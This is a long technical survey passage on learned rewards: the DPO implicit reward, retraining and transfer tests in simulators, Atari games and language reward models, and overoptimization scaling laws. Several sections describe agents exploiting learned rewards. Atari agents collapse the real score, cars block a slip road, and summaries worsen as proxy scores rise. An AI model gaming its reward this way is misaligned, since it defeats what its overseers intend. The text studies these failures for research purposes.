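DPO, the method the Qwen team used to train on preference pairs without a reward model, relies on the missing constant. Rafailov and colleagues derived it by rearranging the RLHF objective. π_ref denotes the starting, or reference, model, and β, as before, denotes the strength of the penalty.

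1. *Start from the RLHF objective.* For each prompt, training looks for the policy π that maximises the average of r(x, y) − β log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ].

2. *Solve for the best policy.* Define Z(x) as the sum over all answers of π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β), and define π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x). The probabilities in π\* add up to 1. Substituting π\* turns the objective into β log Z(x) minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between π and π\*, a measure of difference that is zero only when the two are identical. Z(x) doesn't depend on π, so the best policy is π\*.

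3. *Solve for the reward.* Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x, y) = β log[ π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β log Z(x).

4. *Put this into the Bradley-Terry formula.* Z(x) is a sum over an enormous number of possible answers, so nobody can compute it in practice. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, and the formula uses only the difference between their scores, so it cancels.

5. *Train the policy directly.* DPO adjusts π to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible, with β log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] as the score of each answer.

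For example, suppose β is 1, the reference model gives answers A and B 50% each, and their rewards are 2 and 1. The best policy gives A about 73% and B about 27%. The implicit scores are log(0.73/0.50) = 0.38 for A and log(0.27/0.50) = −0.62 for B. The scores still differ by 1, and each is lower than its reward by 1.62, which is log Z.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) accurately describes DPO as doing away with explicit reward modelling, but the reward still exists implicitly. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, for a fixed β and a reference model that gives every answer some probability, each class of equivalent rewards has exactly one member of the form β log(π/π_ref). DPO can therefore represent any reward that a separate model could, up to a constant for each prompt.

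The implicit reward depends on both the tuned policy and the reference model. With the same tuned policy but a reference that gives A 80% and B 20%, A now scores log(0.73/0.80) = −0.09 and B scores log(0.27/0.20) = 0.30, so the preference has reversed although the policy hasn't changed. Further tuning the policy for another purpose would also change the scores, so a developer who wants to reuse the reward has to keep both original models and run both on every answer. The frozen pair can score text from any source, as a separate reward model can. But like the unrestricted AIRL reward, the implicit reward consists of a policy's log-probabilities, here measured against a reference, so it is no shorter or easier to read than the policy.

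### Shaping and coverage when the answer is a single action

When a labeller judges a whole answer, RLHF can be treated as a one-step decision. The prompt is the state, the complete answer is the action, and then the episode ends. The final state has zero potential, so shaping can only subtract Φ(x), which is constant for a given prompt and doesn't affect the best policy. Where an action leads can't change either, because writing a given answer always produces that answer. On this argument, the failure on the changed road has no counterpart in single-answer RLHF.

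The argument holds for one reply to one prompt, but it fails when something outside the model responds. Suppose an assistant can search the web before answering, and the learned reward includes credit for searching itself because searches used to turn up good sources. If someone replaces the search tool with a worse one, that credit has the same problem as the 0 for turning left. Conversations with several turns have this problem too, since users may react differently from those in the training data. So do scores for unfinished answers, because the value of a promising first step in a proof depends on whether the model that continues it can finish.

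Even for single replies, the argument does not solve the problem of coverage. Suppose labellers have compared A with B many times but have never seen a third answer, C. The comparisons determine the gap between A's and B's scores but do not constrain C's score. Suppose also that the reference model gives A and B 49.5% each and C 1%, with β at 1 and rewards of 2 for A and 1 for B. If the reward model scores C at −5, the best policy almost never writes it. If it scores C at 10, the best policy writes it about 98% of the time. Both reward models fit the comparisons equally well, and in the second case the drift penalty is too weak to prevent this outcome.

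DPO has the same gap. A policy that gives A 73% and B 27% predicts the labellers' choices exactly as well as one that gives A 7.3%, B 2.7% and C 90%, because only the ratio between A and B enters the formula. The theorem's requirement that the reference model give every answer some probability doesn't help, since an answer can be possible without appearing in any comparison.

Real preference data are sparser than this example. In the Anthropic dataset that Rafailov and colleagues used, each of the 170,000 dialogues ends with a single pair of answers. The data for a given prompt therefore directly constrain only the difference in reward between those two answers. All other rewards for that prompt depend on how the network generalises from other prompts, and the theorems do not cover whether it generalises well.

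Developers can stay near the data by using the drift penalty or by collecting new comparisons, as Anthropic did weekly. When Rafailov and colleagues didn't have the model that had written the answers in a dataset, they first tuned their reference model on the preferred answers, so that it would start closer to the text the labellers had judged. Someone who freezes a reward model and uses it to train a different policy gives up the fresh comparisons. The drift penalty then keeps the new policy close to its own starting model, which may write answers unlike any that the labellers saw.

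## Retraining tests in simulated control tasks and games

Researchers have run retraining tests in simulators and video games to find out how frozen rewards perform on behaviour that their training data never covered. They train a new policy from scratch on the frozen reward, then score it with the true reward.

A new policy may score badly because the frozen reward favours bad behaviour and the policy learned it. It may also have learned little, because the reward gave too little guidance early in training or the training algorithm was too weak. Plotting the learned reward and the true score during training helps to tell these cases apart. If the learned reward climbs while the true score falls, the learned reward favours the wrong behaviour. If both stay low, the policy got stuck. Training another policy on the true reward with the same algorithm shows how much of the shortfall comes from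 the algorithm.

### A moved wall and a damaged ant

Fu and colleagues ran a harder version of the test, in which the environment also changes, to see whether AIRL's state-only rewards would transfer as their theorems implied. They trained expert policies on the true reward, recorded demonstrations, and gave the IRL algorithms only those demonstrations.

The researchers first tested AIRL in randomly generated environments with 16 states and four actions, where only acting from one particular state earned a reward. When the learned reward could depend only on the state, AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant. The researchers then changed where the actions led, and a policy optimised for the learned reward was still optimal for the true one. When the learned reward could also depend on the action, the new policy did only slightly better than choosing actions at random.

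In the next task, an agent had to reach a goal in a small maze. The way around the wall was on the left during training, and the researchers moved it to the right for the test. Only AIRL's state-only reward consistently produced policies that reached the goal. Rewards that depended on actions favored the old path, which the wall now blocked.

The last task used a simulated four-legged robot called an ant, which the expert policy had learned to move forwards at a run. The researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs, so the old gait no longer worked. A new policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward turned the ant to face forwards and crawled with the hind legs, which no demonstration had shown. The table gives average scores over five runs. GAIL imitates an expert without trying to recover a reward, and GAN-GCL is a relative of AIRL that evaluates whole trajectories instead of single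 steps.

| What controlled the disabled ant | True score |
|---|---|
| New policy trained on the true reward | 315.5 |
| New policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward | 130.3 |
| New policy trained on GAN-GCL's state-only reward | −43.4 |
| New policy trained on GAN-GCL's state-action reward | −44.8 |
| Policy that GAIL had learned on the healthy ant | −58.8 |

The copied policy was nearly optimal on the healthy ant but failed to move the disabled one forwards at all. This is good experimental support for Ng and Russell's claim that a reward can transfer a task to settings where a policy can't. But the transfer was far from complete, since the ant trained on the learned reward scored only 41% of what the true reward achieved. Fu and colleagues described the behaviour their rewards produced in changed environments as "optimal or near-optimal", which overstates this result. GAN-GCL's results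 also show that making a reward depend only on the state is not enough if the algorithm learns the original task badly, as GAN-GCL did.

### Attempts to repeat the ant result

Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, ran AIRL on the disabled ant but could not match the published performance, so their comparison table reuses the original 130.3. For the copied policy, the table gives −29.9, which was the score in the maze. Their own method, f-IRL, adjusts a state-only reward until a policy trained on it visits states in the same proportions as the expert. Policies trained on f-IRL's reward scored 141.1 on the disabled ant, and those trained with an older method, maximum entropy IRL, scored 145.5. With up to 50 demonstrations, f-IRL's best run reached 232.5, though a best run overstates typical performance. The AIRL figure is therefore less certain than the general finding, since two other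 methods also learned rewards that got the damaged ant moving.

Zhang and colleagues attributed several teams' poor results with AIRL to the choice of training algorithm. Fu's team had used an algorithm that maximises reward alone. Ni's version of AIRL used soft actor-critic (SAC), which needs fewer trials but gives the policy a bonus for varied behaviour. According to Zhang's theorem, this bonus ties the learned reward to the original environment. To test their explanation, Zhang's team learned some rewards with SAC and others with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that they used without the bonus. They then trained new policies on both kinds of reward.

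Zhang and colleagues tried five transfers: three between mazes with different walls, one to the disabled ant, and one to an ant with legs twice as long. When they learned the reward with PPO and trained the new policy with SAC, the results came close to training on the true reward in all five. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly. The good results didn't depend on a lucky stopping point, because rewards saved at six points late in training all worked.

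This may not fully explain why Ni's team failed. Zhang's theorem assumes an expert who maximises only reward, whereas Ni and colleagues had trained their expert with SAC as well. They also used SAC for f-IRL and maximum entropy IRL, whose rewards did transfer. Even without a change of environment, their AIRL policies reached at most 19% of the expert's score on four standard movement tasks, despite what the team called "tremendous tuning". Zhang and colleagues got AIRL with SAC to imitate experts well by training the policy for several rounds between updates of the classifier, so Ni's problem could have come from too little policy training between updates.

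The five transfers also show how much the result of a retraining test depends on the algorithm used for retraining. With a reward learned by PPO, new policies trained by PPO did well in the simplest maze, but only SAC gave good results in all five tests. Someone who had tried only PPO could have concluded that the reward didn't transfer, when the problem was the algorithm used in the new environment.

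Some learned rewards pass the retraining test when the environment is unchanged. Ni and colleagues learned rewards from a single demonstration on each of the four movement tasks, then trained new policies from scratch. Policies trained on rewards from f-IRL and maximum entropy IRL earned 79% to 102% of the expert's true score. AIRL was tested on only one task because it had done so badly on the others, and the policies trained on its reward scored about zero.

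The method used to learn a reward can also make it useless afterwards. Like AIRL, GAIL trains a classifier and rewards the learner for passing as the expert. Fu and colleagues pointed out that once the learner imitates the expert perfectly, the best classifier gives every step a 50% chance of being the expert's. A new policy would get the same reward for everything it did. AIRL avoids this by including the learner's action probabilities in the classifier's formula, so the part it keeps as a reward still varies after the learner matches the expert.

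### Frozen rewards in nine Atari games

All of those rewards came from demonstrations. In theory, noisy comparisons narrow down a reward more than demonstrations do, but they have done worse in retraining tests. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) taught agents to play nine games without giving them the score. They combined expert demonstrations with comparisons between pairs of clips about 1.7 seconds long. In most experiments, a program made the comparisons by looking up which clip had earned more points. In the fullest version, the program supplied 6,800 labels over 50 million steps of play, and the team updated the reward model throughout.

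Ibarz and colleagues tested whether a finished reward model trains an agent better than one that is still being updated. They took the reward model from the most successful run in each of nine games, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside a changing reward, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In these three games, the learned reward rose steeply while the real score collapsed, because the agent had found ways to earn the learned reward that were useless or harmful in the game.

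Continued labelling had protected the original agents from this. When an agent starts exploiting a loophole, clips of the exploit appear among the pairs to compare, the labeller marks them down, and the next version of the reward closes the loophole. Ibarz and colleagues saw scores drop temporarily during ordinary training while the learned reward rose, but exploitation persisted only when the feedback had stopped. The learned reward worked as long as people kept updating it with new labels, much like the preference models that Anthropic replaced every week.

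The reward models in this experiment took only the last few frames on the screen as input, not the agent's actions, and the rules of the games stayed the same. A shaped reward attached to actions therefore can't be the explanation here, although it could be in the maze.

Part of the problem was timing. The learned reward usually matched the game score fairly well over 1,000 steps of play, but less closely over 25 steps. Ibarz and colleagues concluded that agents could exploit this mismatch in games where a badly timed reward can be collected again. Suppose the reward model gives a reward when the character reaches for a key, rather than when it picks the key up. In normal play this makes no difference, because the character then takes the key. But a new agent could keep collecting the reward by reaching for the key repeatedly without taking it.

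Reward sizes were also hard to learn, because error-free comparisons like the simulated judge's show which clip is better but not by how much. A reward model could distinguish a clip worth 11 points from one worth 100 only if its training data happened to include comparisons with clips of intermediate value.

These failures would have been hard to predict from the reward model's accuracy. In Montezuma's Revenge, a reward model learned from simulated labels agreed well with the score when the team tested it on play by its own successful agent. But that agent had no reason to visit the situations where the reward was wrong, and a new agent might encounter them early.

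### When a better runner leaves a worse reward

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) set out to find what makes a frozen reward more or less likely to fail, which the Atari test, half a page of a longer paper, had not examined. They called the original policy the sampler, because its behaviour supplies the clips that the judge compares, and the new policy the relearner.

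McKinney and colleagues ran their main experiment on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose true reward is its forward speed minus a small penalty for effort. A simulated judge compared 50-step segments using the Bradley-Terry rule, applied to the true reward. In every run, the judge made 2,000 comparisons over 50 rounds. The researchers varied only how long the sampler practised between rounds, from about 20,000 steps per round (1 million in total) to about 160,000 (8 million in total). For each practice budget, they learned ten rewards, froze them, and trained five relearners on each.

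More training improved the samplers, the policies trained alongside the learned reward, but it made the relearners, the new policies later trained on that reward, perform worse. The rewards that had produced the fastest-running samplers were the worst at teaching a new policy to run. Judging a reward by its sampler's performance would therefore have meant choosing the wrong one for training a new policy.

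McKinney and colleagues looked for an explanation in the comparisons used to train the reward. The sampler with 160,000 steps of practice per round soon runs well, so most of its 2,000 comparisons are between two stretches of good running. With the small budget, the sampler improves slowly, so the comparisons cover bad, middling and good running more evenly. A relearner starts by flailing, and a reward trained almost entirely on good running has learned little about which kinds of flailing are progress towards running. The sampler didn't have this problem, because the early versions of its reward were trained on clips of its own early attempts.

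This explanation is plausible, but they offered it as a hypothesis and didn't report a direct test, such as adding comparisons of clumsy running to the large-budget data to see whether the relearners recover. They also repeated the budget experiment in a ten-by-ten grid where the agent had to reach one corner, and more practice didn't significantly hurt the relearners there. They suggested that in such a small world the sampler either finds the best policy or fails completely, which leaves little room for a gradual decline.

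In the small grid, McKinney and colleagues also measured how far each learned reward was from the true one using EPIC, a distance that ignores differences due to shaping or scale. After about 400,000 steps of practice, the distance began to grow, but the relearners performed as well as before. At least in an easy environment, then, a reward can get worse by EPIC's measure without producing worse policies.

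Ni and colleagues had also trained new policies from frozen rewards on HalfCheetah, and those policies matched the expert almost exactly. So the decline McKinney's team found doesn't happen with every learned reward, even on HalfCheetah. This doesn't prove that demonstrations are better than comparisons, because the two teams used different versions of the task and different learning methods, and Ni's team didn't vary how long the original policy trained.

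### Averaging five reward models

McKinney and colleagues found a different kind of failure in a larger grid, 20 cells by 20. A wall with a narrow gap divides the grid into two rooms, and the agent earns reward by staying in the inside room. The sampler soon learns to stay there, so few of its clips show the outside room, and the comparisons hardly constrain the learned reward for that room. Neural networks sometimes give very high scores to cells that rarely appear in their training data. The researchers called these errors "reward delusions".

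A delusion outside the inside room does no harm to a sampler that never leaves that room. But in this grid, the team computed the relearner's policy directly from the frozen reward instead of letting it learn by trial and error, so its policy depended on every cell's score. If a mistaken cell outside had the highest score, the relearner went there. With a single reward network, some relearners did much better than their samplers and almost as many did much worse, with true scores near zero. The team then trained five networks on different resamplings of the comparisons and used their average as the reward. With the averaged reward, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler, and the samplers' own performance hardly changed.

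Averaging helps because the networks tend to make different mistakes. Suppose the inside room is worth 10 per step, and one network wrongly gives an outside cell 30 while the other four give it 0. The average for that cell is 6, so the relearner stays inside. If all five networks made the same mistake, averaging would not correct it. The result comes from one small grid, and McKinney and colleagues did not report whether averaging would have helped the HalfCheetah relearners.

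### Whether a discarded reward was ever a reward

This may not matter to someone who only wants a policy that works in the training environment, since they can keep the sampler and delete the reward. McKinney and colleagues accepted this but objected to calling such a method reward learning. They saw it as at most a way of learning a policy from preferences, with the reward model serving as a helpful bias during training. They thought people often have good reason to want an actual reward function, for example to train a new policy later with a stronger algorithm or a different network.

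Papers often justify reward learning by claiming that a reward is succinct and transferable, then evaluate only the policy trained alongside it. A good score for that policy is not evidence of either property. In HalfCheetah, the policy's score and the reward's performance in retraining even moved in opposite directions.

But a retraining test is a demanding standard for a learned reward. A reward that can't guide an untrained agent may still rank good runs correctly, which is all that best-of-N sampling or data filtering requires. If the coverage explanation is right, the HalfCheetah rewards may have been of this kind, poor at training a new agent but reasonably good at ranking competent runs. The rewards in Atari and the two-room grid had a more serious fault, because they gave their highest scores to bad behaviour. That undermines any claim that they modelled what the judge wanted, whereas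 being poor at training a new agent does not.

The standard also applies better to individual rewards than to methods. Ibarz and colleagues used the same method in all nine games, and the frozen rewards led to a collapse in three of them. Applied to the method, the standard would oddly imply that it learned a policy in Hero and a reward in Pong. Each reward has to be tested for reuse separately, which takes a lot of computation because it means training at least one more policy.

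### Repairing a hand-written reward

The most favourable results come from a method that doesn't learn the whole reward. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start with a reward that a person has written and add a learned correction, g:

repaired reward = written reward + g

One task is to control a fleet of self-driving cars on a motorway so that traffic flows well. An obvious reward to write is average traffic speed, but a policy trained on it makes the cars block the slip road so that slower vehicles can't join. Most of the behaviour that the written reward favours is sensible, so g may need to change the scores of only a few situations.

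Each cycle of the method trains a policy on the current reward, and a judge compares runs of that policy with runs of a reference policy, such as one that copies a few human drivers. The reference policy doesn't have to be good, only different enough to expose what is wrong. The method then adjusts g to fit the comparisons under two extra rules. g should stay close to zero when the written reward already ranks a pair of runs correctly, and when it doesn't, g should lower the worse run's score without changing the better run's. These rules suit written rewards that score runs too high, which the researchers think is the usual fault. The rules' influence fades over successive cycles in case the fault lies elsewhere.

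Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried the method on traffic, pandemic lockdown rules, insulin doses for diabetes, and a toy grid where an agent waters tomatoes. The method matched or beat every alternative they tried, including learning a reward from scratch, and usually needed fewer comparisons. The repaired rewards also reliably trained new policies with different random seeds. In the traffic and pandemic tasks, training for longer gave the same or better true scores. In the insulin task, the true score eventually fell when training ran longer than it had during the repairs.

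The repaired rewards may have held up better than the Atari ones because each cycle searched for comparisons where the current policy was exploiting the reward. The written reward also still contributed in situations no comparison covered, where a reward learned from scratch relies entirely on its network's extrapolation. But if that helped, part of what carried over to new policies was a rule that a person had written. The test was also mild, since it changed only the random seed, not the environment. The insulin result suggests that the repairs covered only the mistakes that policies could find in the amount of training they were given.

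### Simulated judges and simple goals

In nearly all the comparison experiments, a program chose between the clips using the true reward. McKinney et al. and Hatgis-Kessell et al. generated the choices with the same Bradley-Terry formula that their reward models assumed. Confused or careless labellers therefore can't explain the failures, which makes the failures more worrying. The successes are less impressive, though, because real labellers don't follow the formula.

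Ibarz and colleagues hired human labellers for some of their Atari runs. The labellers made mistakes in 5% to 10% of comparisons, which had little effect in most games but seriously hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge. In Pong and Breakout, the labellers cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so under the learned reward it was sometimes worthwhile for the agent to let the ball pass and get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game doesn't deduct points for dying, and the agent became passive.

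A test that uses the game score as the true reward counts all of this as error. That seems right for the dropped balls, since no labeller would have wanted them. But labellers could reasonably want a character to stay alive, and a reward that captured this preference would be faithful to them while differing from the score. Retraining tests in games can't settle whether a reward is faithful to people, because they use the programmer's score as the measure of what people want.

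The true rewards were also simple. In HalfCheetah the reward is close to a weighted sum of the network's inputs, yet a reward network trained on 2,000 comparisons could still fail when used to train a new policy. McKinney and colleagues warned that remedies that worked at this scale, such as averaging reward models or training the sampler less, may not work for larger problems. The relearners also started from random movement, while a chat assistant's policy starts as a fluent language model. A reward that can't train a policy from random behavior may therefore do less harm for chat assistants, but one that scores bad answers highly would still be a problem.

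## Transfer tests of language reward models

Researchers rarely run a full retraining test on a language reward model. Instead, they usually test a finished reward model on a policy, task or language outside its training data. They use it either to pick answers by best-of-N sampling or as a training target for reinforcement learning. Success in best-of-N sampling is a poor predictor of success in reinforcement learning.

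### Picking answers and training a policy

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested many reward models in both uses. Its benchmark has 1,865 prompts on factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. About 70% of the prompts came from real chatbot conversations that no earlier benchmark had used. For most prompts, a reward model passes if it scores the one correct answer highest of four, so guessing would pass 25% of the time. The best reward model scored 84.1, and the Skywork model that Amazon later used for Rufus-Air scored 78.4.

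The team then checked whether these scores predict anything useful. In the first experiment, the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. Each of 113 reward models scored the answers, and the team used the one it scored highest as the reply, a method called best-of-16 sampling. Across the reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and average test result was 0.87, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

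In the second experiment, the team used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model with PPO, and scored each run by its best checkpoint's average on nine tests. Tulu averaged 54.1 before this training, and 60.3 when tuned instead by DPO on the preference data that the team also used for its reward models. The best PPO run beat the DPO version. RewardBench 2 was useful for identifying poor reward models but not much use for ranking the rest. Reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on it produced policies about as good as the DPO version.

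Even that plateau depended on a match between reward model and policy. Results fell sharply in two cases:

- the reward model had a different lineage from the policy, meaning that it came from a different chain of base and fine-tuned models;
- the reward model had learned from a different collection of prompts (Skywork's) than the one used in PPO (Tulu's).

The difference in lineage hurt performance more. Some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores did not improve the policy at all, and a weaker drift penalty did not close the gap. The best-of-16 results still tracked benchmark scores, even though the same Tulu model had written those answers. A reward model could therefore rank Tulu's answers well and still fail to improve Tulu when used to train it.

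Malik and colleagues advise developers to use the benchmark to choose a reward model for best-of-N. For training, they advise developers to "take the recipe" of a high-scoring reward model and rebuild it in their own setup rather than download the finished network. This advice implies that the portable part of a reward model is its data and training method. Anthropic did something similar in 2022, when it kept its comparisons and rebuilt the preference model every week.

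### How far the lineage finding reaches

The mismatched models in this experiment were closely related. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B both descend from the Llama 3.1 base model, and the damage appeared when a reward model built on the first was used to train a policy from the second. If tuning by two different developers is enough to cause trouble, reward models from unrelated families might do worse. The team didn't test this because each model family has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and PPO is harder to set up when the reward model and policy use different ones. All the reward models tested share Tulu's tokenizer.

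All 17 runs also started from the same policy. If the Llama-based reward models had also trained a Llama Instruct policy badly, the fault would lie in those reward models and not in the mismatch. Training both policies on both kinds of reward model would separate the two explanations.

Other teams have trained policies with reward models from unrelated model families, with mixed results. Amazon's Rufus-Air, a GLM model, improved on two open-ended tests after training with a reward model derived from Qwen. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports a broader comparison that used each of several published reward models to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The table gives results for four of these reward models.

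| Reward model used in training | AlpacaEval (general requests) | Arena-Hard (difficult requests) | FoFo (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 23.73 | 42.31 | 37.00 |
| InternLM2, 7 billion | 48.57 | 45.26 | 30.60 |
| Skywork, 8 billion | 50.01 | 39.84 | 32.40 |
| InternLM2, 20 billion | 51.68 | 37.27 | 34.80 |
| Skywork, 27 billion | 50.56 | 39.22 | 32.20 |

The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model appears to be the one built on Llama 3.1, which would make it the reward model in the table most closely related to the policy. It did no better overall than the InternLM2 models, which is evidence against a simple rule that lineage decides the outcome, though these reward models also differ in size and training data. All four doubled the AlpacaEval score and lowered the FoFo score, so whether a reward model "transferred" depends heavily on the test. The paper's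 own 7-billion-parameter reward model, POLAR-7B, raised all three scores, to 72.30, 61.95 and 45.70.

*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) goes further and recommends a scorer from a different family. It argues that a scorer from the policy's own family can only reweight what is already likely under the policy, whereas an outside model adds independent information. Policies trained this way beat their untrained starting points in 52.5% to 71.4% of comparisons. But the reward is the probability another language model assigns to an answer, with no human preferences involved, so the result doesn't directly contradict RewardBench 2's.

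Benchmarks must also miss something besides lineage. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared two reward models that write out a reason before choosing between answers. Qwen3-14B scored 87.9 on RewardBench 2, and RRM-32B scored 88.5. Each then trained a Qwen3-8B policy under the same conditions. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed on general, scientific, coding and instruction-following tests.

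Lai and colleagues attribute this to unsound reasons behind correct choices. A stronger language model judged the reason unsound for 36.7% of RRM-32B's correct choices on RewardBench 2, compared with 20.1% of Qwen3-14B's. Qwen3-14B, the better trainer, also belonged to the same model family as the policy, so lineage could still explain its advantage. The team then trained Qwen3 reward models in two ways, rewarding either the right choice alone or the right choice with a sound reason. The models trained for sound reasons produced better policies, and lineage can't explain that difference because both kinds started from the same model.

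Developers have found the same weakness in benchmarks. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that a higher score on the original RewardBench didn't always lead to a better policy, and that larger reward models worked better. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) claims to correlate much more closely with best-of-N and PPO results than other benchmarks do, so better test data may partly fix this weakness.

### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

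Suppose a reward model scores answers A, B and C at 1, 0.98 and 0, and this order is correct. One policy writes A and B half the time each, and another writes A and C half the time each. Best-of-N will pick A from either policy whenever it appears. Reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between scores, because it strengthens an answer according to how far its score exceeds the policy's average. A is only 0.01 above average for the first policy, but 0.5 above for the second. If B is in fact much worse than A, training will barely push the first policy towards A, even though the reward model ranks the answers correctly.

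Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, call this spread the reward variance, the average squared distance of a policy's scores from their mean. It is 0.0001 for the first policy and 0.25 for the second. They proved that the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount has a lower bound that grows as the variance shrinks, in proportion to

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

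With everything else equal, that minimum is about 14 times as long for the first policy, even though the reward model is equally accurate in both cases. They also proved, for a simplified kind of policy, that one reward model can train one group of policies quickly and a second group arbitrarily slowly, while another reward model does the reverse.

To test the theory, they trained a small language model, Pythia-2.8B, against several rewards, using a published reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judgement. Five learned rewards differed in how many of their comparisons involved the policy's own answers, and the rest came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. A sixth reward kept ArmoRM's exact ranking but moved its scores closer together. The table shows four of these and ArmoRM itself, all on a common scale.

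| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the policy's answers only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned from half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned from UltraFeedback answers only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward raised the true score much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on a learned reward worked better than training on ArmoRM directly, but with longer training its gains levelled off sooner and could reverse. Across the six rewards other than ArmoRM, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true score after one pass, and an average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94. Accuracy alone correlated negatively with the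 gain, mostly because the team had deliberately included an accurate reward with low variance.

The last two columns matter most for reuse. Training a reward model on other models' answers made it better at judging such answers but worse at judging the policy's own. Public benchmarks consist of other models' answers, so a reward model can score well on them and still train a particular policy badly. When Razin and colleagues trained Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies with four published reward models, the best reward model depended on the policy.

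Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, then asked which scoring mistakes do harm. They proved that a wrong score for an answer the starting policy almost never writes has a negligible effect on training. This guarantee weakens quickly as training gets longer, because the answer must be exponentially rarer for it to hold. They also found that a correct score can slow training down. If a policy often writes a mediocre answer and rarely writes an excellent one, reinforcement learning may settle on the mediocre answer for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answer a low score prevents this delay.

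The same mistake can therefore be harmless for one policy and serious for another. This could help explain the lineage finding if models related to a reward model's base tend to write answers that the reward model separates well, but neither paper isolates lineage. Another possible cause is that reward models give higher scores to the style of familiar models. Shang and colleagues also built accuracy measures that give more weight to harmful mistakes. These usually predicted training results better than plain accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

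### How far a policy can push the score

A reward model that is initially a good training signal can stop being one as the policy changes. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They trained several policies on one reward model for summaries of Reddit posts, varied how far each could drift from its starting point, and asked labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. A little training improved the summaries. With more, the reward model predicted further gains while labellers liked the summaries less, and eventually its scores became negatively correlated with their preferences.

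Measuring this curve in detail with people would take a huge number of labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" judge. It labelled pairs of answers, the team trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then it optimised against the smaller models while watching the gold score. With d for the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the optimised and starting policies, the gold score followed

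best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast the true score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it. If α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-N, the true score peaks at d = α/2β = 2, which means choosing from about 150 answers, since the divergence for best-of-N is log N − (N − 1)/N. At d = 4, or about 24 million answers, the chosen answer is no better on average than a random one. Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-N formula from choices among up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

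Random errors alone would not produce this fall. If a score is the true quality plus well-behaved noise, choosing answers with high scores also favors those whose noise happens to be high, so true quality rises less than the score does, but it still rises. Gao and colleagues concluded that the noise must be less well-behaved or that something else goes wrong, such as scores becoming inaccurate on unfamiliar answers.

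Larger reward models and more comparisons both gave higher gold scores, although fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely helped. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law relating scores to the amount of data. Overoptimization also occurs in methods that don't train a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to results from DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4 judging quality. A simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the fall in quality is better established than the exact formula.

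One result favours reusing a reward model across policies of different sizes. Policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, trained against the same reward model, reached their peak gold scores at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The larger policy gained less because it started with a higher score, but it didn't exploit the reward model more. This supports OpenAI's decision to train three sizes of InstructGPT on one reward model. Both policies were GPT-3 models tuned on the same demonstrations, so the test didn't cover policies of different lineage.

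These curves also limit what we can conclude about judging from RewardBench 2. Choosing from 16 answers moves the output distribution by a divergence of only about 1.8, according to the best-of-N formula, whereas Gao and colleagues tested up to 10. A good result at 16 shows that a reward model can pick well from a handful of ordinary answers, but not that it would still pick well from thousands.

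A reward model is portable as a judge if it ranks answers from a new source well enough for the amount of selection a developer intends. To be portable as a training target, it must also give usefully different scores to the answers that the new policy is likely to write, and its scores must stay accurate as the policy moves away from those answers. A developer can check the first kind of portability fairly easily by collecting some answers and asking people to compare them. For the second, the only convincing check so far is to train a policy and evaluate it without using the reward model. Reinforcement learning can still do better than best-of-N, as Gao and colleagues found when it reached a higher peak gold score with a matched reward model.

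### News articles and other languages

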